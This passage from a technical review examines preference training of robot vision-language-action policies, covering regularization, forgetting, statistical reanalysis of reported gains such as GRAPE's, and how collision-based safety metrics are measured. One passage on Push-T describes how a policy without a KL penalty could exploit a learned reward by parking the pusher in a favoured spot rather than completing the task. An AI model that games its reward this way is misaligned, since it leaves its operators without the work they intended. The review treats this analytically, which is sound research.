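FKPD uses $\mu = 1$ for most of the manipulation tasks, so training lowers the winner's error three times as strongly as it raises the loser's. For the locomotion tasks it uses $\mu = 2$, at which the loser no longer affects training and FKPD is close to imitating the winners.

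Shan and colleagues tested FKPD on six simulated MetaWorld manipulation tasks, using 2,500 recorded attempts per task by a mediocre policy. The policies received the robot's state rather than images, and a trained agent supplied the preference labels. With 20,000 segments, each compared once, FKPD averaged 71% success, compared with 68% for contrastive preference learning, a related method for a simpler kind of policy, and 51% for SFT on the winning segments.

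They also compared FKPD with Diffusion-DPO and with a version without regularization. The table shows the relative change since the start of preference training, measured in success for the first three rows and in total reward for the last three, which are simulated running robots.

| Task | FKPD | Diffusion-DPO | No regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | +40% | +22% | −42% |
| Opening a drawer | +47% | +7% | −74% |
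| Pressing a button | +59% | +61% | −100% |
| Walker | +75% | −89% | −95% |
| Hopper | +65% | −34% | −98% |
| Half-cheetah | +15% | −45% | −101% |

Shan and colleagues also tracked denoising errors on the drawer and walker tasks. Without regularization, the policy ranked winners above losers more reliably as training went on, but its errors on both rose sharply. The errors also rose noticeably with Diffusion-DPO, while FKPD kept both near their starting values. Denoising error is only a stand-in for probability, but this is the most direct robot evidence of the effect in the first table.

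The results support keeping an imitation term, but they don't show that forward KL is better than reverse KL. As Shan and colleagues point out, the reference errors that Diffusion-DPO subtracts inside $\sigma$ are fixed numbers that only change the weight of each pair. The comparison is therefore between an active penalty and an almost inactive one. The published settings cover only FKPD, so a poor choice of $\beta$ may explain part of Diffusion-DPO's collapse. On the locomotion tasks, (33) suggests more simply that FKPD's gains come from imitating the winners, and the ablation has no diffusion policy trained that way.

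### FDPP

A reverse KL penalty can also be active if training evaluates it on the policy's own actions. Chen and colleagues do this in FDPP, which learns a reward from comparisons and then fine-tunes a diffusion policy by reinforcement learning. They collect attempts by the pretrained policy, draw 1,024 random pairs of moments from them, and have a person mark the better one in each pair. They train a reward network $\hat r$ on these labels using the Bradley–Terry model (1). The reward of an action chunk is the sum of $\hat r$ over the states the robot passes through while executing it.

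Chen and colleagues treat each denoising step as a decision. Each step draws from a Gaussian, so its log-probability is easy to compute, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, can train the policy without the intractable total in (20). The same trick makes the KL penalty computable. The divergence between the final chunks is at most the sum over the denoising steps, which gives the objective

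$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \hat r(s_{t+j})\Big] - \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(a^{k-1} \mid a^k, o)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{k-1} \mid a^k, o)\big) \qquad (34)$$

If both Gaussians have the same variance $\sigma_k^2$, each divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma_k^2$. The plus sign before $\alpha$ in the paper must be a misprint, because it would reward departures from the pretrained policy.

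In Push-T, the T-shaped block task, the new preference was to keep the pusher out of the bottom-right part of the workspace. Fine-tuning probably raised the share of attempts that stay out of this area from 0% to 100%. The results table gives these figures as the share that enter it, but the accompanying text and pictures show the opposite. In block stacking, one preference was for aligned centres and another for aligned edges. Fine-tuning reduced the final distance between the blocks' centres from 3.9 to 0.9 cm, and the final angle between the blocks from 33° to 21°.

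| Task and preference | Success before | Success after | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, avoid an area | 98% | 90% | 58 | 120 |
| Stacking, align centres | 88% | 92% | 122 | 131 |
| Stacking, align edges | 88% | 96% | 122 | 118 |

The success rates are all even numbers, which suggests 50 trials each. If so, none of the three changes is clearly larger than chance could produce. Push-T's length doubled, which is stronger evidence, since the pusher now has to take a detour.

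On Push-T, a large KL weight left the policy's behaviour almost unchanged, so it complied less with the new preference. A smaller weight improved compliance, but success dropped considerably when the weight became too small. This happened because the learned reward scores the pusher's position and ignores the block. Without the KL penalty, a policy can collect reward by staying in a favoured spot without pushing the block. The KL term is the only part of (34) that favours finishing the task. In stacking, the preference and the task overlap because well-aligned blocks are part of a good stack. Chen and colleagues describe the effect of the KL weight in stacking as more complex and recommend no general value.

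### Evidence for the other safeguards

Adding an imitation loss is the best-supported remedy. In Wu and colleagues' ablation, it raised success from familiar starts from 13% to 87%, and FKPD's results also support it. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, however, removing the pairs with the most similar answers worked better than adding an imitation term. In robotics, this filtering would also remove the pairs that are most informative about fine errors, such as a firm grasp paired with a near miss. Random losers such as VISTA's probably carry less of the risk that similar pairs do, but they teach less.

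LoRA freezes the original weights $W_0$ and adds a small, low-rank correction $BA$. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe robot actions in ordinary words so that the training data resemble what the underlying model already knows. They argue that LoRA can then teach the model the actions without erasing its other abilities. Their evidence comes from imitation learning. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that under reinforcement learning, LoRA prevents forgetting only when combined with a large pretrained model and training on the policy's own attempts.

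DoRA, a variant of LoRA, separates the length of each weight vector from its direction:

$$W = m \odot \frac{W_0 + sBA}{\lVert W_0 + sBA \rVert} \qquad (35)$$

where $m$ holds the trainable lengths and $s$ is a constant. Liu suggests that DoRA preserves the directions, and with them the link between words and images. But $BA$ changes the directions in (35) too, so the formula doesn't guarantee this. On the three LIBERO suites where Liu repeated the tests for both methods, DoRA scored 76%, 78% and 64%, and LoRA 75%, 77% and 64%. Each OpenVLA policy faced only the suite it had trained on, so the scores don't reveal whether either method protects other skills.

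Small learning rates are common but largely untested as a safeguard. The Liu and Xia papers both used $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and neither reports varying it. Shan and colleagues' common settings start lower, at $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and decay to $10^{-6}$ over 400,000 steps. Their unregularized policy's success rate at pressing the button still fell to zero, so a small learning rate is not enough when training is long.

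The gap between winner and loser is a poor signal for early stopping because it can grow throughout a collapse. The winner's own log-ratio or denoising error on held-out pairs would show displacement, and trials on the robot would show its consequences. Liu stopped after 500 steps, and π0.5 scored exactly as it had before on all four suites. The training did no visible damage, but it may have changed the policy very little.

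When training introduces a mistake, fresh rollouts can capture it for use as a losing example in the next round, but rollouts of one task would not reveal that the policy has forgotten another. Xia and colleagues combine fresh attempts with old demonstrations, making each batch half expert actions, one quarter operator corrections and one quarter failures. Repeated rounds improved performance on the trained task, but no experiment isolates the effect of fresh data on other skills.

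Researchers can also merge the old and new weights after training. *MAPS* (2025) describes ReVLA, which interpolates between the pretrained and adapted vision encoders because action training had degraded the encoder's depth perception. Merging is particularly easy with LoRA because the midpoint between $W_0$ and $W_0 + BA$ is $W_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}BA$. A researcher can therefore scale the correction $BA$ without retraining and measure old and new skills at each setting. ReVLA's evidence comes from imitation learning, so it is still unclear whether merging preserves skills after preference training.

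### How to measure the loss of skills

A proper test compares the policy before and after preference training on $M$ tasks that are absent from the pairs. With $c_i$ for the success rate on task $i$, the average loss is

$$F = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(c_i^{\text{before}} - c_i^{\text{after}}\big) \qquad (36)$$

The test set should include new instructions in familiar scenes. If every preference pair shows a cup being placed on a saucer, the test set should also include an instruction to put the cup in the bowl beside the saucer. A policy that still moves the cup to the saucer has stopped following the instruction, though its success rate on the training task may have risen.

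The number of trials matters too. With 50 trials on one task, a drop in success rate from 80% to 70% is barely larger than its sampling error of 9 points. Averaging over ten such tasks reduces the error to under 3 points.

Few preference papers come close to this standard. GRAPE's success rate rose on new objects and reworded instructions that its preference pairs didn't cover. But these tests are variations of the tasks it trained on, so they measure how far the improvement spreads, not what happened to unrelated skills. Moletta and colleagues say their method retains knowledge from the pretrained policy, but they tested only the preferred folds.

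Xia and colleagues ran the most direct retention test. They trained policies on altered scenes, then retested them on three original tasks. Average success fell after imitation, DPO and TPO, stayed level after KTO and rose after APO. They describe imitation's 8.7-point drop as severe catastrophic forgetting, but with 50 trials per task, that drop has a sampling error of 5.5 points. APO's results also varied by task, with success rising from 46% to 62% on stacking but falling from 44% to 40% on three-piece assembly. Training included 20 demonstrations from the original scenes, and the tasks themselves were not new, so the test shows how well policies retain a task while still training on it.

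### Forgetting in VLAs under other kinds of fine-tuning

Researchers have measured forgetting much more thoroughly for imitation learning. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), π0 and GR00T N1.5 learned the ten tasks of a LIBERO suite one after another. The table shows the average drop in a task's success rate, in percentage points, as the policy learned later tasks.

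| Training method | π0, object suite | π0, long tasks | GR00T, object suite | GR00T, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task only | 70 | 56 | 75 | 76 |
| New task, with a penalty on changing important weights | 61 | 54 | 77 | 73 |
| New task, with replay of old data | −1 | −7 | 0 | 8 |

Replay mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into the training data, here about 20% of each task's data. A negative number means old tasks improved. With only 2% of the data replayed, the two VLAs lost 10 to 20 points, compared with 40 to 50 for small policies without pretraining. Like FKPD's imitation term, replay keeps training the policy on its old data. Directly penalizing changes to the weights barely helped.

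A few steps of fine-tuning often restored tasks the robot seemed to have forgotten, so in those cases the network still held the knowledge. Briefly retraining the robot after preference optimization would show whether a missing skill can be recovered quickly or is gone.

Other abilities of the underlying model can suffer more. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, on robot data alone cut its POPE score from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score near zero suggests that the model no longer answers in the expected form, though it may still recognize the objects. Mixing in an equal amount of visual question answering data did not prevent the decline.

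These figures don't carry over directly to preference training, which usually takes fewer steps and also pushes the policy away from recorded behaviour. The π0.5 policies would allow a direct measurement on LIBERO because they start from one checkpoint that handles all four suites, whereas Liu's OpenVLA policies start from a separate checkpoint for each. Training that π0.5 checkpoint on pairs from the object suite and testing it on the other three suites would give the average loss in (36) over 30 tasks absent from the pairs.

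## Whether the reported gains in task success hold up

Zhang and colleagues report that GRAPE raises success by 51.79% on in-domain tasks, which resemble its training tasks, and by 58.20% on unseen ones. Both figures are averages of relative gains. In-domain success rose from 45% to 67.5% on the real robot, a gain of 22.5 percentage points or 50% in relative terms. In SimplerEnv it rose from 28% to 43%, a gain of 15 points or 53.6%. The two relative gains average 51.8%.

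The 58.20% also comes from averaging relative gains, which average 71.7% across five groups of unseen real-robot tasks and 44.6% across three groups in SimplerEnv. This method gives more weight to improvements from a low starting point. On three tasks that test words such as "left" and "right", successes rose from 6 to 14 out of 30, a relative gain of 133%. On four tasks with reworded instructions, they rose from 18 to 20 out of 40, a relative gain of 11%.

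| Test | SFT | GRAPE | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, in-domain | 45.0% | 67.5% | 22.5 | 50% |
| Real robot, all 30 tasks | 32.3% | 50.3% | 18.0 | 56% |
| SimplerEnv, in-domain | 28.0% | 43.0% | 15.0 | 54% |
| LIBERO, four suites | 74.7% | 80.2% | 5.5 | 7% |

### How much of GRAPE's gain could be luck

The appendix to GRAPE gives ten attempts per task on the real robot, so each policy had 300 runs in total but only 40 on the four in-domain tasks. The SFT policy succeeded in 18 of the 40 and GRAPE in 27. For a success rate $\hat p$ measured over $n$ runs, the 95% Wilson interval is

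$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \qquad (37)$$

This gives 31% to 60% for the SFT policy and 52% to 80% for GRAPE. Newcombe's method, which *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) uses for VLA success rates, combines two such intervals $(l_1, u_1)$ and $(l_2, u_2)$ into one for the difference:

$$\hat p_1 - \hat p_2 - \sqrt{(\hat p_1 - l_1)^2 + (u_2 - \hat p_2)^2} \quad\text{to}\quad \hat p_1 - \hat p_2 + \sqrt{(u_1 - \hat p_1)^2 + (\hat p_2 - l_2)^2} \qquad (38)$$

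For the in-domain tasks, the interval for the gain runs from 1 to 41 percentage points, so the gain is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Five of the nine additional successes come from one task, putting corn in a bowl, where the count rose from 2 to 7.

The result over all 30 tasks is much firmer. GRAPE succeeded in 151 of 300 runs and the SFT policy in 97, and the interval for the gain is 10 to 26 points. Formula (38) assumes that all runs are independent, but the ten attempts at each task share its objects and difficulty. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) resamples whole tasks instead of single runs to account for this. Treating each of GRAPE's 30 tasks as one observation gives a similar interval, 11 to 25 points. GRAPE did better on 24 tasks, worse on 3 and equally well on 3, so lucky runs on a few tasks can't explain the gain.

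The "unseen" tasks may not all have been new to the policy. The SFT data already included 50 demonstrations of pressing buttons and 50 of knocking things over, and five of the seven tasks in the "action generalization" group involve one of these actions. The other two are towel-folding tasks, where successes rose from 2 to 5 out of 20. The preference pairs came from 15 real-robot tasks that the appendix does not list, so some of them may also be test tasks. In SimplerEnv, five attempts at each of the four in-domain tasks would make 20 trajectories, but the preference dataset has 80, and the appendix does not give the source of the other 60.

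The LIBERO gain also has problems. The first version of the paper reported 2.7 points, about half the revised figure, and the revision doesn't explain the change. The paper's description of its preference data is inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues list 20 trajectories in total, but they also describe collecting five for each of the ten tasks in a suite, which would make 200. They used a separate released OpenVLA checkpoint for each suite, so a total of 20 would leave about five per policy, fewer than one per task. Their SFT baseline of 74.7% is slightly low. Using *vla-eval*, an evaluation tool they checked against published results, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured 76.2% for OpenVLA over 2,000 episodes, close to the published 76.5%. GRAPE's gain over that 76.2% would be 4 points.

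### The rerun in STARE-VLA

*STARE-VLA* also reports SFT results, which provide a baseline for measuring how much GRAPE's loss added in Xu and colleagues' run. Each result in the table covers four tasks, with 300 episodes per task.

| Model and simulator | SFT | After GRAPE's loss | Change in percentage points | Sampling error | Tasks that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 41.7% | 43.9% | +2.2 | 2.0 | 4 of 4 |
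| OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | 15.0% | 18.0% | +3.0 | 1.5 | 4 of 4 |
| π0.5, SimplerEnv | 57.1% | 53.6% | −3.5 | 2.0 | 1 of 4 |
| π0.5, ManiSkill3 | 25.6% | 22.6% | −3.0 | 1.7 | 1 of 4 |

The changes are small but consistent within each model. All eight OpenVLA results went up, and six of the eight π0.5 results went down.

Xu and colleagues reported the best of 50 checkpoints, which makes the OpenVLA gains less convincing. If all 50 were exactly as good as the SFT policy, each score on 1,200 SimplerEnv episodes would have a sampling error of 1.4 points. The best of 50 independent scores would be about 3.2 points above the true rate, more than the reported gain of 2.2 points. Neighbouring checkpoints behave alike, so the actual bias is smaller, but it could still account for much of the gain. Xu and colleagues describe this selection for preference training and reinforcement learning, but not for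 SFT.

The result for π0.5 looks worse given the same bias, because even the best of 50 checkpoints from preference training scored lower than the SFT policy it started from.

Xu and colleagues did not fully replicate GRAPE. They averaged the log-ratios, used a fixed set of 50 pairs per task, and labelled the pairs by outcome instead of with GRAPE's full score. Because of the labelling, a fairer comparison is the GRAPE ablation that pairs a random success with a random failure, where in-domain success on SimplerEnv rose from 28% to 35.5%. Even that gain of 7.5 percentage points is more than three times the gain Xu and colleagues found.

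Part of the difference probably comes from Xu and colleagues' stronger SFT policy, which did almost as well as GRAPE's policy did on the same four tasks after its first round of preference training. The two test set-ups may differ in details, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that better imitation learning could have produced much of GRAPE's gain in this simulator.

The quality of the pairs may explain why π0.5 got worse. Octo, a much weaker policy, produced the SimplerEnv pairs. Xu and colleagues list two sizes of it with average success rates of 16% and 30%, and neither stacks the cubes in more than 4.2% of attempts. At 4.2%, collecting 50 successes takes about 1,200 attempts, and many of those successes will be clumsy. π0.5 already succeeds 57% of the time, so it has little to learn from them, and the failures show Octo's mistakes instead of π0.5's.

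Xu and colleagues may also have applied the loss to the wrong output. They write that they converted the continuous actions to tokens and compared the tokens' log-probabilities. This is correct for OpenVLA, but π0.5 controls the robot with its flow-matching component, and they describe no surrogate log-probability for it. If they trained π0.5 on token probabilities, the loss changed features that the flow-matching component depends on but was not computed on the actions that component produces.

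Neither explanation is complete, because the stage-aware loss used the same data and raised π0.5 to 60.5% on SimplerEnv, 3.4 points above SFT. Here too, choosing the best of 50 checkpoints could produce a gain of about that size by luck.

Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival method than their own. *WMPO* (2025), which proposes training VLAs by reinforcement learning inside a world model, likewise uses DPO as a baseline and reports that DPO's gains levelled off as the number of rollouts grew. An independent group with no competing method could better settle the matter, ideally by running GRAPE's full procedure on π0.5's own rollouts.

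### CrossVLA and the choice of baseline

*CrossVLA* shows how much a result can depend on the baseline. Liu reports that DPO adds 1.15 percentage points to π0.5 on LIBERO and 10.4 points to OpenVLA. The paper gives two SFT baselines for each model, one from earlier publications and one from Liu's rerun.

| Suite | π0.5, published SFT | π0.5, Liu's rerun of SFT | π0.5 after DPO | OpenVLA, published SFT | OpenVLA, Liu's rerun of SFT | OpenVLA after DPO |
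|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 84.7% | 72% | 74.7% |
| Object | 98.2% | 98% | 98% | 88.4% | 56% | 76.0% |
| Goal | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 79.2% | 70% | 78.0% |
| Long tasks | 92.4% | 94% | 94% | 53.7% | 53% | 64.0% |
| Average | 96.9% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 76.5% | 62.8% | 73.2% |

Liu measures the gain for π0.5 against the published baseline and the gain for OpenVLA against the rerun baseline, in each case the lower of the two. If the rerun baselines are used for both models, π0.5 shows no gain and OpenVLA a gain of 10.4 points. If the published baselines are used for both, π0.5 shows a gain of 1.15 points and OpenVLA a loss of 3.3 points.

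The gain on π0.5 disappears because Liu's untrained copy had already scored above the published figure. Choi and colleagues measured 97.7% for the released π0.5 without training it, which is also above the published average, by 0.8 points. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports 95% on the long tasks for the same released model, higher than Liu's 94% after DPO. With 50 trials per suite, such differences are weak evidence of a real change. The Wilson interval for Liu's 47 successes out of 50 on the long tasks runs from 84% to 98%.

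For OpenVLA, Liu's rerun of the SFT policy is in principle the right baseline, since both policies are then tested under the same conditions, but its success rate is low. On the object suite, it succeeds in 56% of attempts, compared with 88.4% in the published SFT result. DPO raises the rate to 76%, which is still 12.4 points below the published result. Choi and colleagues' rerun reproduces the published average, so Liu's low baseline must come from the test settings.

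Sampling at a temperature of 1.0, at which the policy draws each token according to its predicted probability, can affect the comparison between SFT and DPO. Liu attributes the shortfall to this temperature but argues that it does not affect the comparison. Suppose the best bin has a probability of 90% in each of the seven action dimensions. The policy then picks all seven best bins in 48% of its actions. If preference training raises each probability to 95%, the share rises to 70%, and the robot moves more accurately. A policy that always takes the most probable token would pick the same seven bins before and after training, so there would be no gain. Training on pairs that favour a policy's own action over a noisier copy could raise the probabilities in this way. Testing both policies with the most probable token would show how much of the 20-point gain remains.

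Liu reports DPO results on OpenVLA for three seeds, but the seeds change only the test environment, not the trained weights. All three tests on the object suite gave 38 successes out of 50, which Liu takes as evidence against a lucky seed. At a true success rate of 76%, three such tests would give identical counts about once in 100 times. Their agreement also doesn't show what a second training run would produce.

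The SFT policy has results for only one of the three seeds. On that seed, the version trained with LoRA scored 62% on the object suite and SFT scored 56%. LoRA averaged 75% on the other two seeds, but those test conditions may have been easier, and there are no SFT results for comparison. The version trained with DoRA keeps its 20-point lead over SFT on the shared seed, with a sampling error of about 9 points.

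OpenVLA improves most clearly on the suite of long tasks, where its 64% success rate after DPO is more than 10 points above both baselines. Even there, one baseline is reported as 53%, which is impossible in 50 trials because each success adds 2 percentage points.

### How many runs a gain needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs roughly

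$$n \approx 7.85\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \qquad (39)$$

runs per policy. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. Here is what (39) gives for the results above, if the true rates equal the reported ones.

| Reported gain | Runs needed per policy | Runs used per policy |
|---|---|---|
| GRAPE, real robot in-domain, 45% to 67.5% | 72 | 40 |
| GRAPE, SimplerEnv in-domain, 28% to 43% | 156 | probably 200 |
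| *STARE-VLA*'s rerun, OpenVLA on SimplerEnv, 41.7% to 43.9% | 7,900 | 1,200 |
| *CrossVLA*, π0.5 on LIBERO, 96.9% to 98% | 3,000 | 200 |
| *CrossVLA*, OpenVLA on the object suite, 56% to 76% | 84 | 50 and 150 |

Experiments in this field are usually small. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 VLA papers and found that they typically ran each condition 10 to 20 times and that none gave confidence intervals or paired tests. The one rigorous exception Arkhangelskiy names is the TRI LBM Team's 2025 study of large behaviour models, which used 50 to 200 runs per condition and kept the operators from knowing which policy was running. GRAPE's total of 300 real-robot runs per policy is therefore well above average, but its number of runs on the in-domain tasks behind its headline result is not.

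Blinding matters on real robots because a person resets the scene and often judges the outcome. Arkhangelskiy recommends testing all the policies in one session, in random order, without telling the operator which one is running, and considers this the most valuable single change to the protocol. Zhang and colleagues placed the objects identically for every policy but don't mention blinding or random order.

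Identical starting positions also allow a more sensitive comparison. McNemar's test uses only the starts on which one policy succeeded and the other failed. Suppose two policies are tested on the same 200 starts. Only the new policy succeeds on 12, only the old one succeeds on 4, and the outcomes match on the rest. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. If the pairing were ignored and success rates were near 80%, chance would produce a gap at least as large as this 4-point gain about a third of the time. GRAPE's tables give only totals for each task, so readers can't run this test on its results.

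Researchers can also get more information out of each run. Arkhangelskiy records how long each success took and compares the whole distribution of times. With 30 runs per object, this distinguished π0.5 from ACT, an older policy, while comparing success rates at a fixed time limit did not. Detecting a paired difference of 5 points from success alone would take an estimated 600 to 1,500 runs per object. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a test that stays valid however often the results are checked, so evaluation can stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. This cut the number of runs by up to 70% compared with fixing the number in advance.

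### Variation between training runs

More test runs make the score of one checkpoint more precise, but they don't show whether training again would give the same score. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) compares two model designs on LIBERO-Plus, training each five times with different random seeds. The standard deviations across seeds were 1.2 and 1.5 points. The better design scored 0.5 to 1.7 points higher on every seed, but comparing its second run (77.2%) with the other design's first (79.0%) would have reversed the ranking. A gain of one or two points from a single training run is therefore weak evidence, even when it is measured over thousands of test episodes.

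Variation can be much larger. In *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a VLA's average success differed by 8–10% between identical tests, partly because the policy's diffusion component draws random noise for every action. In the same experiments, a checkpoint from epoch 20 consistently beat one from epoch 80, so when training stops can matter as much as the method. The cloth-folding study found a similarly large spread between runs of a single policy on real robots.

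Preference training adds another source of randomness, because the rollouts that become pairs are a small random sample. A full repeat would collect new rollouts, form new pairs and train again. Neither GRAPE nor *CrossVLA* reports such a repeat. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) does part of this by training its DPO policy with three seeds, but it uses only one seed for each competing method.

Choosing a checkpoint need not bias the reported result if the choice is based on separate tests. In simulation, these require only more computing time. GRAPE makes a single pass through its pairs in each round, which leaves little room for picking a checkpoint that scored well by chance.

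### Benchmarks with no room left

On standard LIBERO, π0.5 can improve by only about 3 percentage points. A method that fixed a third of the remaining failures would gain one point, too little to detect without thousands of episodes. Hung and colleagues reported LIBERO gains of at most half a point above a 94.5% baseline, which are also too small to detect without that many episodes.

High scores on these tasks also don't imply a general skill. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on altered versions of the tasks. Success nearly collapsed when objects started in different places or the task changed slightly, even for models that scored above 90% on the original benchmark. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), OpenVLA scored zero on 6 of 22 fixed alterations to the goal suite, and RIPT-VLA, which had further training by trial and error, scored zero on seven. So extra training can raise the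 standard score without teaching the robot to look for the object. Zhang and colleagues tested GRAPE's LIBERO policies only on the standard tasks, so it is unclear whether the 5.5-point gain reflects better manipulation or better memory of the layout.

LIBERO-Plus leaves more room for improvement. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) quotes 85.7% for π0.5 on it, so a method could still gain about 14 points. Testing on a second benchmark also helps, because a method can exploit one simulator's peculiarities. Choi and colleagues collected published results for more than 500 VLAs and found that 81% had scores on only one benchmark. GRAPE is unusual in having been tested in two simulators and on a real robot, and the agreement between the three makes its reported gains more credible.

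Using more benchmarks also creates more chances for set-up mistakes. Choi and colleagues found that leaving out an undocumented image crop lowers OpenVLA's score by about 3 points. Reading the arm's position from the wrong source lowered another model's score from 97.8% to 42%. If a baseline scores well below its published result, as OpenVLA did in *CrossVLA*, any gain over it is weak evidence of improvement until the set-up has been checked.

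### Imitating only the winners

Preference training gives a policy new successful attempts as well as comparisons. Those successes alone might explain the gain in task success, in which case the losing attempts, the reference policy and the preference loss would be unnecessary. A control for this is to fine-tune the SFT policy on only the winning attempts, using ordinary imitation learning and the same number of updates.

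*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) describes a way to fine-tune π0.5 on its own successful rollouts. The policy attempts each task 30 times, and the simulator's success detector filters out the failures. LoRA fine-tuning then trains the policy on the successes with the usual flow-matching loss. This method needs no more rollouts than preference training and is simpler to run.

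In experiments with controls of this kind, imitation often accounts for much of the gain. It accounted for three quarters of the gain in the DEFLECT experiments, and in FlowPRO's packing task it did much worse than the full method only from unfamiliar starting states. Training on comparisons with failures seems to help most where the policy is likely to make mistakes, which is plausible because imitation gives the policy no examples of what to avoid.

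The *VL-DPO* driving study by Xu and colleagues also allows a comparison with human labels. DPO on human rankings raised the imitation-trained model's score from 7.84 to 8.01. The gain from DPO on Gemini's choices was nearly twice as large, perhaps because they provided up to 11 comparisons per scene, compared with three from the human rankings.

GRAPE does not test a policy that imitates the winning trajectories without comparing them to losing ones. Its closest baseline, step-wise DPO, also uses losing examples. The missing run would take little extra work on the real robot, because Zhang and colleagues already have the winning trajectory for each of the 15 tasks, and adding those to the 320 original demonstrations would enlarge the imitation data by about 5%. If the resulting policy's success rate stayed near 32% over the 30 test tasks, the new demonstrations could not explain the 18-point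 gain. If it came close to 50%, the preference comparisons would have contributed very little.

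## What the reported safety gains measure

Zhang and colleagues also report that a version of GRAPE trained to avoid collisions lowers the collision rate by 37.44%. Like the success figures, this is an average of relative changes. The comparison does not separate the effect of safer behaviour from that of greater skill.

### Steering GRAPE with a lower tolerance

The GRAPE variants share a training loss and differ only in their labels. In the original form of the stage cost in (6), a collision cost counts only where it exceeds its tolerance. Zhang and colleagues lowered this tolerance to make GRAPE-Safety, so attempts that pass close to an obstacle score lower and are more likely to be labeled losers. They made GRAPE-Efficiency the same way, using the path cost. They call the ordinary version GRAPE-TC, for task completion.

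In the published code for the grape task, the collision cost while the robot carries the grape is the amount by which the gripper's distance to each listed obstacle falls short of 0.1, presumably 10 cm. In the grasping and dropping stages, the cost is 1 if the gripper is not above its target and 0 otherwise. Every cost function checks a single point on the gripper, so knocking a bottle off the table with the robot's elbow adds nothing to the collision cost.

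Because the cost term has so little weight in (6), the lower tolerance should hardly matter. Suppose the gripper passes 4 cm from an obstacle, which gives a cost of 0.06. This attempt scores about 0.0001 points lower than one that stays well clear if the tolerance is 0.05, and about 0.0006 lower if the tolerance is zero. GRAPE-Safety and GRAPE-TC should therefore have trained on nearly the same pairs, so their different collision rates raise the same doubt as the SimplerEnv ablation.

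### Collision rates with and without the safety preference

| Policy | Collisions, real | Success, real | Steps, real | Collisions, simulated | Success, simulated | Steps, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.3% | 34.6% | 142 | 66.5% | 27.5% | 73 |
| GRAPE-TC | 38.6% | 58.5% | 132 | 59.5% | 42.5% | 70 |
| GRAPE-Safety | 29.8% | 54.3% | 146 | 46.0% | 37.0% | 74 |
| GRAPE-Efficiency | 58.5% | 51.7% | 126 | 57.5% | 38.5% | 65 |

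GRAPE-Safety's collision rate was 23.5 percentage points lower than SFT's on the real robot and 20.5 points lower in simulation. These are relative reductions of 44.0% and 30.8%, which average to the 37.44% in GRAPE's abstract.

GRAPE-TC, which puts no special emphasis on safety, also collides less than the SFT policy. Its collision rate is 14.7 points lower on the real robot and 7.0 points lower in simulation, compared with 23.5 and 20.5 points for the safety version. The safety version's collision rate is 22.7% lower than GRAPE-TC's in relative terms in both settings, which is a better estimate of what the safety preference adds than the comparison with SFT.

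A policy that succeeds more often can also collide less, because failed attempts tend to be more dangerous. *SafeVLA-Bench*, which checks simulated episodes against a list of safety rules, found violations in 58% of failures and 22% of successes. At those rates, GRAPE-TC's rise in simulated success would lower violations by about 5 percentage points, not far from the 7 observed. Success and safety were less closely linked in the benchmark's kitchen tasks, where five policies had success rates between 43% and 82%, but the share of episodes without a violation stayed between 49% and 52%.

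GRAPE-Safety's success rate is 4.2 points lower than GRAPE-TC's on the real robot and 5.5 points lower in simulation. If the simulated rates again come from 200 attempts per policy, the 13.5-point difference in collisions is probably real, while the difference in success could be due to chance. The real-robot rates are inconsistent with 300 attempts, and the results table doesn't give the number of attempts or define a collision.

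It is also unclear which version finishes more tasks without a collision. On the real robot, the rates in the table are consistent with a collision-free success rate of 24.5% to 54.3% for GRAPE-Safety and 19.9% to 58.5% for GRAPE-TC. To settle this, Zhang and colleagues would have to report how many successful trials involved a collision.

GRAPE-Efficiency took the fewest steps but collided more often than the SFT policy on the real robot, which shows that efficiency and safety can conflict. Its headline gain, 11.15% fewer steps, is again measured against SFT. It took 4.5% fewer steps than GRAPE-TC on the real robot and 7.6% fewer in simulation.

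### What a collision rate leaves out

A collision rate counts a gripper brushing a cup the same as one smashing it, so *SafeVLA-Bench* adds a severity score. For contact force, the score is the excess over a 200-newton ceiling, divided by 200 and capped at 1, so a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 scores 1. Policies can rank differently on frequency and severity. Among nine policies in the kitchen tasks, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes but the highest average severity.

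Neither measure covers harm to people. The 200-newton ceiling comes from a technical specification for robots that work beside humans, but the simulated scenes contain no people. GRAPE's safety version is meant to reduce collisions between the robot and objects.

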